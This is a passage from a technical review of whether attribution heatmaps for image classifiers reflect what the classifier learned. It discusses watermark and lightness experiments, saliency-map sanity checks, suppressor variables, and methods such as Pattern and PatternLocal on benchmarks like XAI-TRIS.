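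Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used corruptions closer to what a microscope might produce. They added two kinds of noise and several degrees of blur to pictures of blood cells and examined four malaria classifiers, one of them a vision transformer. None of the explanation methods they tried, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, was robust. The heatmaps became unreliable at noise levels plausible in a clinic, even where the predicted label stayed correct. The classifiers' confidence also dropped faster than their accuracy. A correct label is thus weak evidence that a classifier is still computing what it did on the clean picture, and the heatmap may have changed because that computation did.

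For the equivariant edits, researchers have begun to enforce the behaviour that Tětková and Hansen only measured. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that encourages consistent heatmaps under geometric changes such as flips. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised a stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 for one vision transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, though accuracy fell slightly. Training directly for stable heatmaps thus achieved a modest gain that training on edited pictures had not. *DAVE* (2026) leaves the transformer unchanged and keeps only the heatmap components that move with the picture under small spatial transformations. Both works address movement of the picture, so the 2023 figures on convolutional networks remain the most direct measurement among these studies for additive brightness shifts.

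## An experiment with watermarks and lightness

Editing a photograph can show that a heatmap depends on brightness, but not whether the heatmap reflects what the classifier learned about brightness. Testing that requires comparing heatmaps of the same pictures from several classifiers that learned different things. Clark and colleagues did this in 2026, once with a watermark and once with the lightness of the whole picture. They chose a watermark because of an earlier experiment on pictures of horses, a well-known success for heatmaps.

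### The watermark on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics of a picture's local edge patterns to a linear classifier. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's LRP heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

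Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the bright patch disappeared from its heatmap. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's prediction changed to "horse". Removing the watermark left the network's prediction and heatmap practically unchanged.

The edits show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark, with or without a heatmap. Later work has sometimes drawn the same conclusion from heatmaps. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained VGG16 on the same benchmark and used a version of LRP that produces many heatmaps for each picture. The watermark scored highly even in the 5th-percentile map, where a pixel is bright only if nearly all the heatmaps mark it, which the paper takes as confirmation that the network relied on the watermark.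 That inference assumes that the watermark would have stayed dark if it had carried no information about the class.

### Three training sets

To test that assumption, Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, scaled them to 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs have a watermark, so a watermark is a clue to the label. In the balanced version, half of each group has one, so it carries no information about the label by itself. The third version has no watermarks.

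The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with some text, near the top of the picture. It covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%. Each of those pixels gets the value

new value = 1 − w × (1 − old value)

where w lies between 0.2 and 0.4. With w = 0.2, a dark pixel at 0.2 rises to 0.84 and a light one at 0.8 rises to 0.96. The watermark therefore brightens the picture and also hides detail, since the difference between those two pixels drops from 0.6 to 0.12.

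For each version, Clark and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers. They trained it 25 times, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training set | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
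|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Ranking the confounded pictures by watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80, because only the dog has a watermark in 64% of dog-cat pairs, and the two pictures tie in another 32%, which count as half. The confounded classifiers combined the watermark with the animal's appearance and reached 0.92. They fell to 0.79 on balanced pictures, where watermarks don't help tell dogs from cats, so they had learned to use the watermark. They also did worse than the other classifiers on pictures without watermarks. They had probably learned less about the animals, since lowering every picture's dog score by the same amount would not change the ranking and so would not affect AUROC.

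### Where the heatmaps put the importance

Clark and colleagues then gave all the classifiers the same test pictures, each with and without the watermark. Their measure, relative importance on the watermark or RIW, compares the average score in the watermark's area with the average score in the whole picture, ignoring signs:

RIW = mean |score| over the watermark's pixels / mean |score| over all pixels

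At an RIW of 1, the watermark area receives 12% of the total, in proportion to its size. At an RIW of 2 it receives 24%, and the maximum RIW is about 8.3. The measure also works for pictures without a watermark, using the pixels where the watermark would have been.

They considered four possible drivers of the heatmaps, along with the possibility that none of them, or a mixture, was responsible:

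| Driver | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | High RIW for the confounded classifiers, even where the watermark is missing, since its absence is also a clue |
| Suppression | Higher RIW for the balanced classifiers than for those that never saw a watermark |
| Novelty | High RIW on watermarked pictures, but only for classifiers that never saw a watermark |
| Salience | High RIW on watermarked pictures for every classifier |

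Salience here means standing out in the image itself, through high pixel values or strong local contrast. The heatmaps would be useful for finding shortcuts only if they reflected how informative a feature is.

The attribution methods were Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that samples random points on the path from the baseline to the picture. For comparison, Clark and colleagues computed the RIW of two maps that involve no classifier. One was the picture itself. The other was the output of a Laplace filter, which subtracts each pixel's neighbours from four times its own value (up to sign), and so gives zero in flat areas and large values at edges. These are the averages for watermarked pictures of cats, and those for dogs were mostly a little lower:

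| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Picture itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the attribution methods' averages were all between 0.97 and 1.24. The methods therefore assigned importance to the watermark whether it had been a useful clue in training, had appeared in training but been useless as a clue, or had never appeared in training. Placing it at random positions gave much the same results.

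Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of a watermark explained 45% for Deconvolution, 54% for LRP-αβ, 63% for Gradient SHAP, 64% for Integrated Gradients and 67% for LRP-ε. The type of training, confounded or balanced, explained only 2 to 3%, although every method gave a slightly higher RIW after confounded training.

The figure of 2 to 3% somewhat understates the effect of training because it is a share of the variation across all test pictures, including those without a watermark, on which the classifiers' heatmaps barely differed. For watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly a tenth of the variation for Integrated Gradients and a fifth for LRP-αβ. Still, this hardly helps someone with one classifier and one heatmap.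 If the watermark's RIW is 1.8, they have no balanced version of the classifier to compare with, so they can't tell whether that is higher than usual.

Salience fits these results best, but not completely. The highest values come from classifiers that never saw a watermark in training, as we would expect if novelty mattered. The difference between these classifiers and the balanced ones explains 10 to 33% of the variation. Clark and colleagues concede they can't completely rule out informativeness or novelty.

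### Inverting the colour encoding

A pale watermark has both high pixel values and sharp edges. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pixel scale reversed, so that 0 was the lightest value and 1 the darkest. This gave the watermark low values but left the scenes and the strength of the edges unchanged. New classifiers trained on these pictures performed about as well as the old ones.

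| Method | Effect of adding the watermark on RIW, inverted encoding |
|---|---|
| Deconvolution | Rises for all three training sets |
| LRP-αβ | Rises |
| Integrated Gradients | Falls for confounded and balanced training, no visible change for training without watermarks |
| Gradient SHAP | Falls for all three training sets |
| LRP-ε | Falls for all three training sets |
| Laplace filter | Rises, as before |
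| Picture itself | Falls |

For LRP-αβ, the paper's results section reports the rise for all three training sets, but its discussion mentions it only for the confounded classifiers and those trained without watermarks.

The attribution formula predicts the reversal for the three methods whose RIW falls. Suppose a pixel under the watermark is at 0.84, one beside it is at 0.4, and the gradients at both have the same magnitude. Gradient times input gives the watermark pixel 2.1 times the score of its neighbour. In the inverted encoding, the values become 0.16 and 0.6, so the watermark pixel gets about a quarter of its neighbour's score. The same holds for Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, because both used an all-zero baseline.

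Deconvolution doesn't show the reversal, which is unsurprising because it doesn't multiply by the pixel value. The paper gives no reason for LRP-αβ's behaviour, which is harder to explain because the pixel values do enter its first layer.

For Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, "salience" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the cause. A viewer would find the watermark equally conspicuous in either encoding, but these methods' heatmaps depend partly on the number that the file format assigns to white. With the inverted encoding, which stores dark as 1, adding the watermark lowers the importance of its area in the confounded classifiers' heatmaps, even though these classifiers depend on it. This error matters more in practice than a false alarm, because someone searching for shortcuts with Integrated Gradients could miss the watermark.

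### Lightness across the whole picture

Lightness is harder to detect with a heatmap than a watermark is, because it has no specific location in the picture. For their second study, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They converted each picture from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation, and trained the classifiers on those three channels.

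They set the lightness by histogram matching, which changes a picture's pixel values to follow a chosen distribution while keeping their order from dark to light. The distributions were Beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1. Beta(3, 3) is symmetric with a mean of 1/2, Beta(2, 4) is darker with a mean of 1/3, and Beta(4, 2) is lighter with a mean of 2/3. Their standard deviations are almost the same, 0.19 for Beta(3, 3) and 0.18 for the other two. The edit is therefore more like adding a constant to every pixel than like dimming the light, which would also shrink the spread.

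For confounded training, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. For balanced training, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The remaining pictures and the whole baseline set had the middle distribution.

| Training set | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on baseline pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
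| Confounded | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Baseline | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The confounded classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64, a much larger drop than in the watermark study. Lightness was a stronger clue than the watermark. All the darkened training pictures showed animals and all the lightened ones showed vehicles, so lightness alone would give an AUROC of 0.875.

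The heatmap measure in this study, relative importance on lightness (RIL), is the lightness channel's importance divided by the average importance of the three channels, again using absolute values. An RIL of 1 means that the lightness channel has one third of the total importance.

Darkened pictures had a lower RIL than baseline pictures, and lightened pictures had a higher one, for all three kinds of training and every method except Deconvolution. If the heatmaps had mainly reflected what the classifiers learned, darkening and lightening should have had similar effects, because they were equally common and informative in the confounded set.

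The formula predicts most of this pattern without reference to what the classifier learned. Suppose that the slopes for the three channels have the same magnitude, and that hue and saturation are both 0.5. Gradient times input then gives lightness a share of L / (L + 0.5 + 0.5), where L is the pixel's lightness. At the mean lightness of each distribution, this gives:

| Picture | Mean lightness | Share of importance | RIL |
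|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened | 1/3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Baseline | 1/2 | 33% | 1.00 |
| Lightened | 2/3 | 40% | 1.20 |

The classifier's slopes are the same in all three rows. The calculation also shows that a zero baseline is arbitrary in these channels. Zero lightness is black, zero saturation is grey, and zero hue is red. Hue runs in a circle, so two almost identical reds can be stored as 0.01 and 0.99. If the slopes are equal, gradient times input gives the second red 99 times the hue score of the first.

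Training did have some influence. The three kinds of picture differed more in RIL for the confounded classifiers than for the others, especially with LRP-αβ. This is consistent with learned use of lightness adding to the formula's effect.

Deconvolution behaved differently. With balanced and baseline classifiers, its RIL didn't noticeably depend on a picture's lightness. With confounded classifiers, it was slightly higher for both darkened and lightened pictures. This matches what those classifiers had to learn, since lightness identified the class only at the extremes. Clark and colleagues call this the desired behaviour, but it is hard to recommend Deconvolution on this basis because it responded least to the watermark in the other study and did badly in Tětková and Hansen's pixel-flipping test.

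### Could the heatmaps be right?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions are "largely independent of the actual model". The results don't fully support this, because a watermark can affect a classifier in all three training conditions. A confounded classifier uses the watermark as evidence. A balanced classifier may use it as a suppressor, since recognising the watermark helps it recover the fur underneath. A classifier trained without watermarks may be disrupted by one.

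The AUROC table suggests that this disturbance was real. Classifiers trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones. If the watermark only hid part of the animal, both watermarked test sets should have lowered the score by similar amounts. The score fell further on the confounded set, where most dogs and few cats had a watermark, so the watermark probably shifted these classifiers' scores towards "cat" on average. The effect varied considerably between classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on the confounded pictures. A faithful heatmap should mark something that changes the score, and the heatmaps of these classifiers had the highest RIW.

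If the slopes were equally steep everywhere, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline would have the same RIW as the picture itself, which is 1.40 for watermarked cats. The measured RIW was 1.72 after balanced training, 1.89 after confounded training, and 2.44 after training without watermarks. The average slope must therefore be about 1.2, 1.35, and 1.7 times as steep at the watermark as in the whole picture, respectively. A good part of the importance comes from the formula's multiplication by pixel values, but the rest depends on the network and how it was trained.

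The measure also discards signs, which may hide the most important difference. If two watermark pixels each have a value of 0.8, a classifier with weights of 1 and 1 assigns them contributions of 0.8 and 0.8, so the watermark adds 1.6 to the score for "dog". A classifier with weights of 1 and −1 assigns them 0.8 and −0.8, which cancel, so the watermark doesn't change its score. Without signs, both totals are 1.6, so the two classifiers have the same RIW if the rest of the picture is the same. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs because they wanted a measure of importance that wasn't tied to a class, and many users view heatmaps the same way. Their result therefore applies to those users, but a signed measure might have separated confounded from balanced training better.

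With the matched pictures, one could calculate how much the watermark changes the class score in each pair and compare that change with the importance the heatmap gives the watermark. This comparison is especially simple with Integrated Gradients, because completeness makes the totals of the two signed heatmaps differ by exactly the change in score. It would show whether the method places that change on the watermark or spreads it over the animal.

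Clark and colleagues mention other limits. They controlled the watermark and the lightness but not the information in the animals and vehicles, so the object may have received at least as much importance as the watermark in some pictures. They also used only one kind of convolutional network, with the default settings of each method.

The 2019 study contains two cases that don't fit the salience account. The deep network's LRP-αβ heatmap didn't change when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the watermark from the horse picture, though that watermark was small. They later grouped the network's heatmaps automatically by similarity and found a cluster of aeroplane pictures with high importance along the borders. Software had padded these pictures to a square, and the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so the heatmaps had revealed a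 real shortcut in an area with almost no structure.

Despite these objections, the experiment still shows that users can't tell from a bright watermark on one of these heatmaps, viewed without signs, whether the classifier treats the watermark as evidence for the class. The stronger claim, that the heatmaps are mostly unaffected by what the classifier learned, would require comparing them with the watermark's measured effect on each classifier.

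### The earlier dispute over edge detectors

Researchers had already argued about the resemblance between heatmaps and edge filters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a heatmap should change when the classifier loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down in 17 steps. At each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. In another test, they shuffled the training labels of the MNIST digits and of Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared the heatmaps from these networks with those from networks trained on the true labels.

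The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods can't help anyone debug a classifier.

In the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by unsigned importance stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because these methods multiply the slopes by the picture, and a picture multiplied by random numbers looks like a noisy copy of itself.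 *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also cites later work in which Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept. This is another reason to suspect that RIW, which ignores signs, makes heatmaps look less dependent on the classifier than they are.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed how edges can enter a heatmap without any multiplication by pixel values. They considered a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the whole picture. Each pixel affects nine units, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the units that are on. In a flat area, all nine units receive the same input and are either all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs. The gradient therefore traces edges even if the filter is random.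 Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. If it does, the outline of a watermark could appear in a gradient heatmap regardless of what the network had learned about watermarks.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of pictures had confounded the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the heatmap for a random network may mark the digit, just as a good heatmap for a trained network does. Similar heatmaps are then weak evidence about the attribution method. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since many of its pictures show one centred object.

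They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should produce different heatmaps. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In their examples, the gradient and Guided Backprop marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. The trained network's heatmaps marked only the espresso, while a random network's marked both objects. Guided Backprop passed the kind of test it had failed in 2018.

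Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap must depend on the classifier. They object that whether a method passes the weight randomisation test can depend on the task, and that both methods pass on their task, so the test gives little help in choosing between them. Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among its metrics for whether a heatmap is faithful to the model.

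The espresso example seems to contradict Clark and colleagues, because two prominent objects appeared in one picture and the heatmap marked only the relevant one. The methods may explain part of the difference, since neither the gradient nor Guided Backprop multiplies by the pixel value. The espresso evidence is also weaker, because it comes from selected pictures, while Clark and colleagues averaged over whole test sets. But the layout of the pictures may matter most. A network can ignore a baboon next to an espresso without classifying the espresso any worse, whereas a watermark over a dog changes the pixels that show the dog. If Clark and colleagues had placed their balanced watermark in an empty margin beside the photograph, a classifier would have had no reason to use it, and a faithful heatmap should have left it dark.

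## Background pixels that tell a classifier how strong the light is

A plain background can help a classifier even if it looks the same for every class, because it may show how strong the light was. Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two paints: A, which reflects 0.8 of the light, and B, which reflects 0.4. The light is either 1.0 or 0.5, and each paint appears equally often in both. Behind the painted object is a grey patch with a reflectance of 0.5. Multiplying reflectance by light gives four kinds of picture:

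| Picture | Object pixel | Background pixel | Object ÷ background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bright light | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| A, dim light | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| B, bright light | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B, dim light | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

An object pixel of 0.8 must be paint A and one of 0.2 must be paint B, but 0.4 could be either. Half the pictures have this ambiguous value, and a classifier given only the object pixel can do no better than chance on them, so its accuracy is at most 75%. The background pixel alone doesn't help identify the paint, because it takes the same two values equally often for both paints. But dividing the object pixel by the background pixel cancels out the strength of the light, so the ratio always identifies the paint.

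Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction, which a linear classifier can compute:

S = log₂(object) − log₂ − 0.18

The constant centres the score, so S is 0.5 for every picture of A and −0.5 for every picture of B. The weights on the two logarithms are 1 and −1, so a gradient heatmap gives both pixels equal importance, although the background is only a suppressor. The classifiers that Clark and colleagues trained on balanced watermarks may have used the watermark in a similar way.

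Integrated Gradients can make the background look even more important. With the average picture as its baseline, it multiplies each weight by the pixel's distance from its average, again in logarithms:

| Picture | Object's contribution | Background's contribution | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bright light | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, dim light | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, bright light | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
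| B, dim light | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For A in dim light, the whole score comes from the background. The classifier's arithmetic is correct, because a value of 0.4 means A only if the light is dim, and the dark patch shows that it is. Someone who expects the heatmap to mark the paint would wrongly think that the classifier had made a mistake.

### Why accurate classifiers use uninformative features

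Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for linear models in brain imaging. A sensor that records only noise can get a large weight because the model uses it to subtract the same noise from another sensor that also records brain activity.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a general case with two features. The label y is 1 or −1. The first feature is y plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. If the two noises have a correlation of c, the weights of the most accurate classifier have the ratio

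w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The second feature gets zero weight only if the noises are uncorrelated, and it can get more weight than the first. If c = 0.8 and s₁ is three times as large as s₂, its weight is 2.4 times as large as the first feature's. Selecting only the top-ranked features would then keep the suppressor.

They also derived what various methods return for this classifier. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor whenever c isn't zero. So does LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input. The pixel-flipping test also counts the suppressor as important, because removing it makes the predictions worse. A heatmap that assigned no importance to the suppressor could therefore score lower on such a test.

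A few methods assign the suppressor exactly zero importance. One is FIRM, which measures how much the classifier's average output varies with the value of a feature. In the paint example, the average score is zero whether the background pixel is 0.5 or 0.25, so FIRM assigns the background pixel zero. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data.

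One version of SHAP uses the correlations to fill in a hidden feature from the visible ones, but it still credits the suppressor in pictures where the classifier needs the background to identify the class. For A in bright light, it gives the background zero because an object pixel of 0.8 is enough to identify the class. For A in dim light, neither pixel is informative without the other, so each gets 0.25.

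### Two standards for a heatmap

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that a heatmap shouldn't mark the background at all. When people hear that a feature is important, they assume it is related to what the classifier predicts. Suppose a disease raises the level of a blood marker, and the normal level differs between men and women, though both get the disease equally often. An accurate classifier corrects for sex, but a clinician who sees "sex" among the important features may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

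*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) proposes a necessary condition for attribution methods, which it calls the statistical association property. A method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, meaning that its distribution differs between classes. The condition doesn't identify which of the associated features the classifier uses, and a completely dark heatmap would satisfy it because it marks no feature as important.

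The opposing view is that a heatmap should show whatever the classifier uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on them will learn to use the cross. A heatmap that marks the cross would be correct, though it would disappoint a user who expected to see the tumour.

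By that standard, the heatmap should also mark the grey patch. Leaving it unmarked would hide a weakness of the classifier from its developer. If someone swaps the grey patch for a white one with a reflectance of 1.0, the background pixel in dim light rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the ratio for paint A falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the classifier outputs B.

A scientist who wants to know which brain regions change with a disease needs the association standard instead, because a region that only helps to cancel noise does not itself change with the disease. Anyone who plans to act on an explanation needs the same standard, since swapping the patch changes the classifier's answer but not the paint. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get another output, may include suppressors, and that changing a suppressor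 has no effect on the real-world target.

To find confounders, a developer has to know whether the classifier uses the background and whether the background differs between classes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* is right that a method which marks suppressors can't identify confounders by itself, since it marks both in the same way. But the developer can check the training data separately for an association between background and class, whereas a heatmap that omits suppressors leaves out part of what the classifier depends on.

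### The Pattern approach

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models, which later papers call Pattern. Instead of reading importance from the weights, it computes how each feature varies with the classifier's output across the data:

importance of feature i = Cov(xᵢ, S)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relationship. For a linear classifier, this amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the paint example, the logarithm of the object pixel has a variance of 0.5, that of the background pixel has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.25. With weights of 1 and −1, the results are:

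object: 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25

background: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

Neuroscientists call this calculation the Haufe transformation and still use it. Two brain-imaging papers from 2026, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, apply it before interpreting their prediction models. The second keeps only the magnitude of the results, because their sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

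The 2021 study by Wilming and colleagues tested Pattern and many other methods on artificial pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. The class determined the values in the upper left and lower left corners. A random disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner, like the grey patch, to subtract the disturbance from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures each and trained linear classifiers on them.

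They scored the heatmaps by AUROC, here the probability that a random informative pixel gets a higher importance than a random uninformative one. With a strong class signal, Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to perfect. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, LRP gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the class signal was undisturbed.

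PatternNet and PatternAttribution can produce a heatmap for a single picture, but in the paper's example those heatmaps closely matched the averages over all pictures and barely resembled the picture they were meant to explain. The paint example has the same problem. Pattern gives the object 0.25 and the background 0 for all four kinds of picture, including the two in which the object pixel could belong to either paint. It therefore describes how the paints differ in general without explaining how the classifier decided about any particular picture.

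Pattern can also mislead someone looking for shortcuts. Suppose that 80% of the pictures of A, but only 20% of those of B, are in bright light. The classifier above is still always right, whatever the mixture of light. But the background pixel now varies with the class, and Pattern gives it 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the object. The positive sign suggests that a brighter background counts towards A, whereas the classifier's weight for it is −1. A developer might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on bright light as evidence for A, and try to fix this.

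### XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends this kind of test to non-linear classifiers. The benchmark has one linear and three non-linear tasks and three kinds of background, and it compares 16 attribution methods. Its pictures contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, mixed with noise:

picture = α × shapes + (1 − α) × background noise

A larger α makes the shapes clearer. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reused three of the tasks, with 40,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels for each version:

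| Task | What distinguishes the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
| XOR | Both shapes are present, with the same sign in one class (both positive or both negative) and opposite signs in the other |
| Rigid | A T or an L in a random position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |

They also used two of the backgrounds. In one, the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at neighbouring pixels. In the other, a wide blur makes nearby pixels share much of their noise. The blur creates suppressors because a pixel just outside a shape can be used to estimate the noise inside it, as the grey patch can be used to estimate the light on the paint.

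The informative pixels are those of the shapes. In the linear task, they include the positions of both the T and the L, since the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T. One metric, the earth mover's distance, measures how far importance would have to move across the picture to match the shapes. The other, which Gjølbye and colleagues call importance mass error, is the share of importance outside the shapes. This second metric doesn't penalise a heatmap for marking only part of a shape, because a classifier may need only that part.

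According to Gjølbye and colleagues, two simple edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, outperformed more advanced attribution methods in the *XAI-TRIS* tests with suppressors. They attribute this to the sharp outlines of the tetrominoes. Edge filters use no information about the classifier, so their success shows that a method can score well by finding the shapes without explaining the classifier. A classifier that uses the blurred noise depends on pixels outside the shapes, but a heatmap that accurately marks those pixels loses points. This scoring is consistent with the association standard, but a poor score doesn't prove that a method misrepresents the classifier.

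The XOR task also shows a gap in the definition of importance. If the two versions of each class are equally common, the T and the L are each positive half the time and negative half the time in both classes. No single pixel is associated with the label, so under a strict reading of the condition, every pixel would be unimportant. The benchmark avoids this by using the shapes themselves as the correct answer. In their 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and call for clear definitions in settings where features interact.

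Pattern fails on the XOR task for the same reason. The pixels of the T don't covary with the output of a perfect classifier, so Pattern gives them zero. PatternNet and PatternAttribution apply the idea inside each unit of a network, but Gjølbye and colleagues report that both have also shown weaknesses on *XAI-TRIS*. PatternAttribution passed the brightness test of Kindermans and colleagues and was among the best methods on the linear pictures, so success on those tests doesn't carry over to non-linear problems.

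### Pattern around a single picture

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to repair Pattern by applying it separately around each picture. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with LIME or a similar method, which fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the picture. It then runs this linear model on the training pictures, giving more weight to those that resemble the picture in question, and calculates how each feature varies with the model's output:

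importance of feature i = Cov(xᵢ, local output) / (Var(local output) + λ)

Var is the variance, and λ is a small number that stabilises the result.

They illustrate the method with three features made from independent random quantities u, v and d, where the label is the sign of u × v:

x₁ = u + d, x₂ = v − d, x₃ = d

The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals u × v, so x₃ only removes d. When u is 2 and v is 1, the slopes for the three features are 1, 2 and 1. The gradient therefore gives the suppressor, x₃, as much importance as x₁. According to the paper's derivation, PatternLocal gives importances in the ratio 1:2:0.

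That derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although the method weights the data by closeness to the picture. In a very small neighbourhood, the data vary about equally in every direction, so the result approaches the ordinary gradient. With a Gaussian neighbourhood whose standard deviation is 1, the same as for u, v and d, the three covariances are about 0.58, 0.92 and 0.17. The suppressor's attribution is much smaller than under the gradient, but not zero. A user therefore has to choose a neighbourhood small enough to describe the classifier's behaviour at this picture and large enough to preserve the correlations in the data.

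PatternLocal generally did better than the other methods on the XOR and Rigid tasks. The exception was the Rigid task with blurred noise, where it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge filters. In another test on the XOR task, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with blurred noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal remained stable, as one would expect if it removes suppressors.

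The comparison favours PatternLocal, however. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on separate pictures to minimise the distance between its heatmaps and the known shapes. PatternLocal has four such settings, LIME has one and the plain gradient has none. Someone with real photographs doesn't know the correct heatmap, so they can't tune the method this way.

The second benchmark was harder. It consists of brain scans with three to five artificial lesions, and the classifier has to tell whether the lesions are compact or irregular. The paper reports the results for all importance scores and again for scores above 0.9 only. Shares on lesions below are 1 minus the importance mass error:

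| Method | Distance error, all scores | Share on lesions, all scores | Distance error, scores above 0.9 | Share on lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
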